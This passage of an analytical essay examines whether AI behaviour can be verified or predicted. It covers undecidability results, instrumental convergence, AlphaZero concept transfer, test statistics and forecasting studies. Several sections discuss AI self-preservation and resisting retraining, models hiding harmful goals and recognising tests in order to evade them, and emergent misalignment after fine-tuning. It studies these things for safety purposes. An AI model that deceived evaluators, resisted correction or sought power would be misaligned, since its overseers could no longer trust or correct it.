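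An obvious objection to all these theorems is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it runs on its own, it must eventually either halt or repeat a state and loop forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that the checker would need a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. Checking is then possible in principle, but the amount of computing power it requires makes it difficult in practice.

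### Certificates for a system that changes

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that a checker can in principle determine whether one finite system is safe, but objects that the check may require an infeasible amount of computation and that its result no longer applies once the system modifies itself.

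To show that a finite problem can still take too much computation, he gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to go through. He shows that some safety questions about a fixed finite system belong to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient algorithm. This result concerns the worst cases, as he says, and engineers can try to design systems that avoid them.

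He also argues that nobody could certify a property across all possible finite hardware. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. But an engineer needs to prove only one such statement, and it may have a short proof. For example, it is easy to prove that a countdown from any finite number stops.

His argument about self-modification is more original. He treats modification as a function that turns each program into its successor, and considers the property that a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Under his assumptions, this property depends only on the program's outputs, and some programs have it while others don't. This part of his argument is valid, since Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program.

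Gumbau Mezquita's own example is a counterexample to his conclusion that, even for a system already known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be safe. He counts a program as safe if it gives an output for every input, and he considers a modification after which a program gives no output for any input except possibly zero. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so the answer for a program known to be safe is always that its safety will be lost. The undecidability in his theorem comes entirely from not knowing whether the present program is safe.

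The conclusion is correct for some other modifications. Suppose a system counts as safe if it eventually answers question A, and its successor will respond to question A the way the present system responds to question B. Knowing that the present system is safe then doesn't help determine whether its successor is, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. So whether a safety certificate still holds after a modification depends on the kind of modification, which engineers can partly choose.

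The theorem also assumes that two programs with identical outputs will have successors with identical outputs. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because two networks that behave identically but have different weights may respond differently to the same further training. An agent that edits its own source code may break the assumption too. Checking such systems may be just as hard, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

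Another of his results covers verifiers that check only a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs. A system can pass all of these tests and still behave badly on other inputs, so testing alone cannot prove that it is safe, although random sampling can support a statistical estimate. He extends the point to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program. If the program doubles any whole number it is given, the verifier can prove that the output is always even without testing every number.

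The same consideration weakens Gumbau Mezquita's claim that anything able to oversee a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would also need an overseer. A small, fixed program can check a proof that was very hard to find. He himself describes a scheme in which the AI must supply a proof of safety before it acts. The drawback is that the AI can't take a safe action unless it has a manageable proof that the action is safe.

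His proofs therefore don't support his general conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Melo and colleagues mention a network whose output passes through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. The output will stay in that range however much the network changes, as long as the network can't change that function. For real systems, a certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next. Developers can halt the system and check it again after each change, or permit only changes that provably preserve the certified property. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both options and concedes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

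### Exact results and coarse ones

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who thinks a useful AI has to be unpredictable, offers a different reason why prediction might fail. A process is computationally irreducible if its exact result can be found only by running all its steps. Many processes have shortcuts. If a population starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation, adding the new bacteria one at a time for 30 generations takes more than a billion additions, but doubling the total takes only 30 steps. Wolfram believes that many complex processes have no such shortcut. If an AI were one of them, we could learn exactly what it would do only by running it or a copy.

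His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. One of the 256 such rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so the halting problem applies to it.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must meet the strictest standards, such as perfect precision, unlimited time or success in every case. No science meets those standards. For example, a forecast of 14.5°C is good if the temperature turns out to be 14°C.

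He draws on experiments that Israeli and Goldenfeld report in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without tracking the individual cells. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the black regions shrink at a steady rate.

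Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse enough view, which is more than these experiments show. The search found no coarser description for sixteen rules, possibly because it ran out of computing power. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and they found a fully predictable description of it, which they call trivial. It tracks a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces, so it predicts only that the pattern will be absent. Even if almost every automaton has a simple description at a large enough scale, as they argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that description may leave out what we wanted to know.

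For AI, then, it matters whether the harm we fear shows up in a coarse description. Such a description would probably include a data centre's total power use, but probably not a single message containing instructions for a weapon.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe a more encouraging automaton, in which each cell holds both a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, and the digits follow a simple rule that ignores the letters. Anyone can predict the digits, even though nobody can find a shortcut for the letters. An engineer might try to build an AI in the same way, with a simple cut-off switch that the AI's calculations can't affect. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this, but it is difficult to keep the switch independent of a capable agent that can act on the world.

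### What an engineer may conclude

No tool can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. A tool that never approves a harmful program can be expected to reject some harmless ones, and a certificate for one version of a system may not cover the next.

She cannot conclude that her own system is impossible to verify, let alone that it is unsafe or that she could not switch it off. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that results of this type rule out guarantees of 100% security, and that some of the theorems rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Losing a complete guarantee matters a great deal to someone who, like Bess in his earlier work, would wait for complete certainty, but less to someone who would accept for AI the kind of assurance we accept for aircraft.

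She also can't conclude that a proof is feasible just because no theorem forbids it. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, has worked for restricted tasks such as train scheduling. To verify an AI acting freely in the world, she would need a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof and an accurate model of how people and institutions would respond to the AI's actions. No one can yet supply either, which supports step 2 much better than the halting problem does, but further research could change that.

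## What can be known about a mind more capable than ours

People predict one another's behavior without proof, using what they know about human nature, what is physically possible and how someone has behaved before. All three have counterparts for AI, and step 2 of the argument for caution is strong only to the extent that these leave an AI's behavior unpredictable.

### The designers' intentions and the human template

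The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent's intelligence alone reveals little about what it wants. In his view, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom still thinks people could predict its motives from the goal its designers gave it, from the human being it copies, or from the means that almost any goal requires.

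If designers can give an AI a goal that it will keep, anyone who knows the goal can expect the AI to pursue it, and a more intelligent AI to pursue it more resourcefully. This is how a chess novice knows that Deep Blue will try to win. But Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas a modern model gets whatever goals it has from training, and these may not be the ones its developers intended.

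In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes two ways an AI can end up pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The developers may reward the wrong thing. One simulated gardener, which scored well when it saw few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

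Thorstad doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand language. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why that would be wrong. It understood its task better than the gardener did. But a model trained to give acceptable answers will give one here whether or not it would act that way, so the exchange is better evidence of the model's moral knowledge than of its goals.

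Inheritance would be a better guide to an AI's motives if anyone could build the kind of AI Bostrom has in mind, a detailed copy of a person's brain running on a computer. The copy might keep that person's motives even after engineers made it more intelligent, though he warns that the copying or the later changes could corrupt them. Language models resemble people much less closely. They learn from human writing, but to predict text they have to imitate swindlers as well as nurses, and they learn how both talk and reason without necessarily acquiring the motives of either. Developers then train them to behave more like the nurses, and anyone who wants to know whether this succeeded must again rely on the designers' competence.

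### Do most goals require the same means?

Bostrom's remaining method of prediction doesn't require knowing the AI's final goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources. An agent that wants to achieve something next year has a reason to still exist then. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because an agent with new goals won't work for the old ones. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice these reasons, so these predictions should improve as AI becomes more capable. Even Yampolskiy, who set out to prove that a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable, believes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

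Several philosophers have since objected that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values his time more. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by hoarding resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that part of the difficulty is that Bostrom's argument relies on the idea of "promoting" a goal without explaining it. Earning money may promote the robot's goal compared with sitting still, but not compared with walking straight to the shop.

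Gallow then calculates how much convergence there would be if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires come at random from all possible desires. If she has n options and nothing favours any of them, she has a 1/n chance of choosing each. Gallow finds three kinds of option that she is more likely to choose: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve her present desires and those that give her more choices later.

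A simple example shows the last of these. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where Sia can pick any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a three in four chance of taking the second door. But a prisoner choosing from 50 meals has more choices than a general choosing between two battle plans, and still has less power. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that his results give at most weak support to the forecast of catastrophe.

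Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more favourable verdict by defining power differently. He treats each course of action as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent gains power when it keeps every lottery it could already choose and adds new ones. If it always picks the lottery with the highest expected value by its own standards, this can't make it worse off, whatever it wants. Survival then counts as a gain in power, assuming that a surviving agent could do nothing and so get whatever would have followed its death. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Most real choices add some possibilities and remove others, and in those cases his definition may not rank the options.

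He proves that no other definition would fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. In position A it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth should choose A, because it can rule out the tenth, which would still have a 1-in-12 chance under B. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which instrumental convergence was meant to make unnecessary.

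The prediction that agents will seek power is much firmer when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent of the kind Tarsney describes, so most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already had excellent prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. When there are many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and rarely leads to dominance, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

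Thorstad replies that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney grants that an AI might likewise be averse to seeking power, but answers that someone who knows nothing about its preferences should think an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion. That is reasonable if we know nothing, but developers don't choose a model's goals at random. They try to train such aversions into it, and how well they succeed matters more to the forecast than any calculation about random desires.

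Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. This seems right about the moment after the change, but is less convincing about an agent that learns today that its operators will retrain it tomorrow. That agent still has the goal today, and preventing the retraining would serve that goal. Gallow's calculation also supports Bostrom's view here, since the preservation of desires is one of the three biases he finds.

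### Limits that no intelligence can pass

Vinge claimed that the future beyond superintelligence is unknowable. Some people who otherwise took his forecast seriously disagreed, including Bostrom and Michael Nielsen, both of whom Yampolskiy quotes. Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and found it "ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions" about a world dominated by AI. He thought predictions might be much less reliable than before, but people could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

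In a reply to his critics, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) softened his claim, describing the progress that superhuman intelligence would bring as "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) took this to mean that Vinge did not literally think the future was unknowable, and found the milder wording hard to object to. The milder wording also gives much weaker support to step 1, because we can understand something less well and still know enough to make a decision about it.

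Nielsen noted that people can discover new limits on what is possible without new experiments. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems have no efficient solution, so even a superintelligence could not solve large cases of them. Such research could continue during a pause in AI development because it doesn't require building the AI.

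We can be only as confident that a limit applies to a more capable AI as we are in the argument for that limit. Much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and messages depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard to solve but haven't proven to be. Someone who relies on that encryption to contain an AI is assuming that the AI won't find a method people have missed.

The more serious drawback is that proven limits rule out little of what people fear. No signal can travel faster than light, but light could cover the distance from London to Sydney in about 0.06 seconds. An AI could deceive an official, design a virus or take over a power grid without breaking any law of physics, so physics is little help in telling a safe AI from a dangerous one.

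Bostrom wanted to predict both what a superintelligence would do and what it couldn't do. He expected it to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This forecast depends on the AI wanting more matter and energy than it can find on Earth, so it is no stronger than the instrumental convergence thesis. He also expected competing AIs to follow some of the principles of economics. That prediction seems safer, because agents that waste resources tend to lose out to those that don't.

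His boldest suggestion was that people might predict the long-term future by asking what the creators of the first superintelligence would value. The superintelligence would share their values, and its advanced technology would let it gradually reshape the world to contain as much as possible of what they valued. If designers could reliably pass on their values, people could predict the outcome without being able to predict the AI's actions, but the tomato gardener example shows how easily designers can fail to pass on even a simple value.

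### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

We might also learn what a more capable mind knows. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

They did not ask AlphaZero to explain its moves, which it can't do. They looked inside its neural network. When AlphaZero considers a position, each unit in the network takes a numerical value, and these values change as it explores possible continuations. For each candidate concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. They then searched for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

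v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ stands for the units' values along the preferred line, and z⁻ for their values along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. They chose the solution with the smallest total weight, so that each concept would depend on few units.

Many of these concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

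The pupils were four grandmasters, all former or current world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
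| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it looks pointless, because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

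The study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. It had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do so anyway. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge no human could learn.

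Other studies of chess networks give mixed evidence on whether such systems share our concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in a program trained without human games, which suggests that different minds studying the same subject may arrive at some of the same ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network of about grandmaster strength. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in its layers. Their best method was right about 80 to 85% of the time in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 its accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, not far above guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers represent the game in alien terms. Another possible explanation is that those layers are close to choosing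 a move and no longer need to track the concepts that led to it.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that no AI's thoughts could be permanently beyond human understanding, as ours are beyond an insect's. All thinking is computation, he says, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can, given enough time and memory, which technology can supply.

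The premise about computers is a standard result, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's search by hand would reproduce its computation, but too slowly to benefit from it, and they might not understand what it achieved. The grandmasters' progress is better evidence that people can follow a superhuman player's ideas, because the grandmasters learned from a few solved puzzles and then applied the ideas themselves. But this evidence covers only one game, and some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

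Understanding an idea afterwards is also different from foreseeing it, as Deutsch accepts. He would treat a true artificial general intelligence as a person, free to choose its own aims, and he says nobody could prove from its initial state that it would never have a given thought. His universality claim is therefore compatible with step 1.

Schut and colleagues read AlphaZero's ideas from its internal activity, so they didn't have to trust it to report them honestly. But they needed a finished AlphaZero to study, so developers could not use the method to learn about a superintelligence before building it. They could still use it to learn from today's systems before building slightly stronger ones.

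### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Most of what developers know about a new model comes from trying it out. Suppose they run 10,000 tests and it never does anything harmful. If the true chance of harm in each test is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

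(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure per billion uses, the developers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

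Whether 300,000 failures in a billion uses would matter depends on how severe each failure is. For a customer service department, 300,000 rude replies in a billion would be a good record. If a single failure could cause an irreversible disaster, even one in a billion might be too many, and no feasible number of tests would show whether the system was safe enough.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the developers wrote 100 scenarios and ran 100 slightly reworded versions of each, they may have learned little more than they would from 100 tests, in which case the limit rises to about 3 in 100. The calculation assumes, too, that the developers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If the AI can form plans they don't understand, they may notice far fewer than half.

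Above all, the calculation applies only if real use resembles the tests. Users will make requests that the developers never imagined, and some will search for requests that cause harm. Once one user finds such a request, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate in use could then be many times higher than the limit, even if the statistics are correct.

### Different goals that pass the same tests

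The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that any finite body of evidence about an AI's behaviour fits many different sets of goals, so testing can't establish which of them the AI has. For example, one assistant might want to help its users, while another wants to help them only until it gets a chance to take control of the computers it runs on. The two would behave identically in every test that doesn't offer this chance, so no number of such tests would tell them apart.

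The obvious reply is that all learning from experience has the same problem. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits both the theory that emeralds will stay green and the theory that they will turn blue next year. We dismiss the second theory because it is more complicated, nothing we know about minerals would explain the change, and we have no reason to pick next year over any other. We judge people in the same way. A bank manager can't rule out that an employee who has been honest for 20 years is waiting for a chance to steal a large sum, but he can reasonably trust her with the keys.

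This reply defeats the claim that we can never have good evidence about an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that our current evidence is good. The manager knows a lot about people in general, including how they grow up and how rarely they keep up a pretence for 20 years. We have much less experience with AI. The suspicious theory is also more plausible for an AI than for an emerald, because an AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. As Thorstad says, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would not help itself by announcing its plans.

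Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 review that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This undermines the assumption that a model will behave in real use as it does in tests. More realistic test questions can't easily fix the problem, because a model given questions copied from real conversations might still notice some other sign of a test and behave differently.

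Clean test results are weaker evidence that a model is safe if a harmful model could recognise the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her model has a harmful hidden goal. If a model with such a goal had a 50% chance of misbehaving in each test, then by Bayes' theorem ten clean results should reduce her estimate to about 0.01%. But if it would recognise every test and behave perfectly, even ten thousand clean results should leave her estimate at 10%, because a model without the goal would produce the same results. Similarly, the chess novice couldn't tell Deep Blue from RandomBlue by a move he considered equally likely from either.

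A model would have to be very good at recognising tests, or very cautious, to escape detection this way. If it failed to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaved in each of those, 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose it. It could avoid exposure by misbehaving only when it was sure the situation was real. But then it would also behave well in real use whenever it was unsure, which gives developers a reason to make tests and real use hard to tell apart.

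A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, so recognition alone does not prove bad intentions. Developers can compare how a model behaves in tests it identifies as tests with how it behaves in tests it appears to take for real use. A large difference would be a warning. Finding no difference would provide only limited reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To rule that out, developers would need to detect the recognition inside the network, much as Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's plans inside its network.

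## How well the behaviour of present AI systems has been predicted

Researchers have made many forecasts about existing models and checked them against the models' later behaviour. Some results surprised nearly everyone. But a surprise supports step 1 of the argument for caution only if it was unforeseeable, meaning nobody could have predicted it with the evidence and methods available at the time. A behaviour may instead have been unforeseen because nobody looked for it. How well forecasts do also depends heavily on what people are trying to predict, which ranges from a model's average score to what an agent will do in a day of unsupervised work.

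### Average performance and sudden abilities

The most reliable forecasts concern a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of a text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

N is the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has a loss about 16% lower, provided it also gets enough data and training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

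People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the loss is a poor guide to its abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller versions would have expected the larger ones to fail too.

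Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in models' abilities often come from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score on whole answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. They found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

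By this account, forecasters missed many jumps that they could have predicted by scoring each digit separately. But they would have had to choose this finer score in advance. That is easy for arithmetic, but it is harder to define partial progress towards finding a security flaw or persuading an official to do something.

Forecasts of when AI would reach a given level have been less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put it at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

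Extrapolating a trend came closer, but it also fell short. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour for the best model. At that pace it would have reached a little over three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for the best model that month was more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error because it had few tasks that long. METR had also noted a faster recent pace, a doubling about every four months, which would have given about eight hours. A better forecast was therefore possible with the information available, but a forecaster had to decide whether to rely on the recent trend or the longer one.

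### Single answers

An average score doesn't show which questions a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. Someone who knows only this figure has to give every question, from the easiest to the hardest, the same 79.8% chance of being answered correctly.

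The researchers tried to improve predictions by rating what each question demands on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge such as natural science, and complications such as how unusual the question is. Most questions get a rating between 0 and 5 on each scale. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and human raters checked a sample. For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess.

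The main measure of the predictors' accuracy was the AUROC. If we pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the predictor had never seen, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it had never seen. The predicted chances of success were also close to the real success rates, off by 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

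The results for individual models give some idea of whether larger models are easier to predict. The last three rows are for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion weights | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
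| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion weights | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Among models that answer directly, larger ones were more predictable on both familiar tasks and new benchmarks. Among reasoning models, larger ones were more predictable only on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to their questions, because the strongest models failed too few and the weakest passed too few for a predictor to learn much about where a model starts to fail. If they are right, harder questions would make strong models look more predictable than they did in this study.

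This kind of forecast gives the chance that an answer will be right, but it doesn't predict what kind of error a wrong answer will contain. The kind of error hardly matters for a mathematics question, but it can matter when an agent is acting for someone. An agent that fails to book a flight may have done nothing, or it may have bought far too many tickets.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

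Ten thousand tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test by estimating how often the model would misbehave if it received the same request many times. An ordinary test records only whether it misbehaved. A request that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and that rate is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared.

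They then looked at the most dangerous requests. As the number of requests grows, the worst one becomes more dangerous, and it does so in a regular way. If p(n) is the probability of misbehaviour for the worst request among n, then roughly

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test set. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 1 in 470 and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests without seeing a single failure could then expect trouble after release.

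To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for information on each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution.

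They also tried forecasting misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 different sets of background instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power or help it avoid being switched off. For the instructions most likely to produce the bad choice, the forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

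These are good results for events that ordinary testing would have missed. They show that a failure which first appears after release may have been foreseeable from tests that contained no failures. However, the method has limits that matter for agents. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence because that takes little computation, although a model could give the same information in many other words. The researchers also had to name the behaviour beforehand, so nobody can use the formula to estimate how often a model will do something that nobody has thought of.

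### What training does to the rest of a model's behaviour

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a behaviour of this kind that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They gave models further training on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model. On a selected set of questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the training, while the original model gave none.

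Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. One interpretation is that the model learned something general about the kind of assistant that would put a flaw in a user's program without mentioning it.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether experts would have predicted their results. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is some of the best evidence for step 1, because the researchers considered the results unlikely even after reading a description of them.

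This spread surprised researchers only the first time. Researchers later saw a similar spread in a model that had learned to cheat on realistic programming exercises, and a developer can now test for it after any new stage of training. Researchers still cannot predict which other narrow lessons will spread, or how far.

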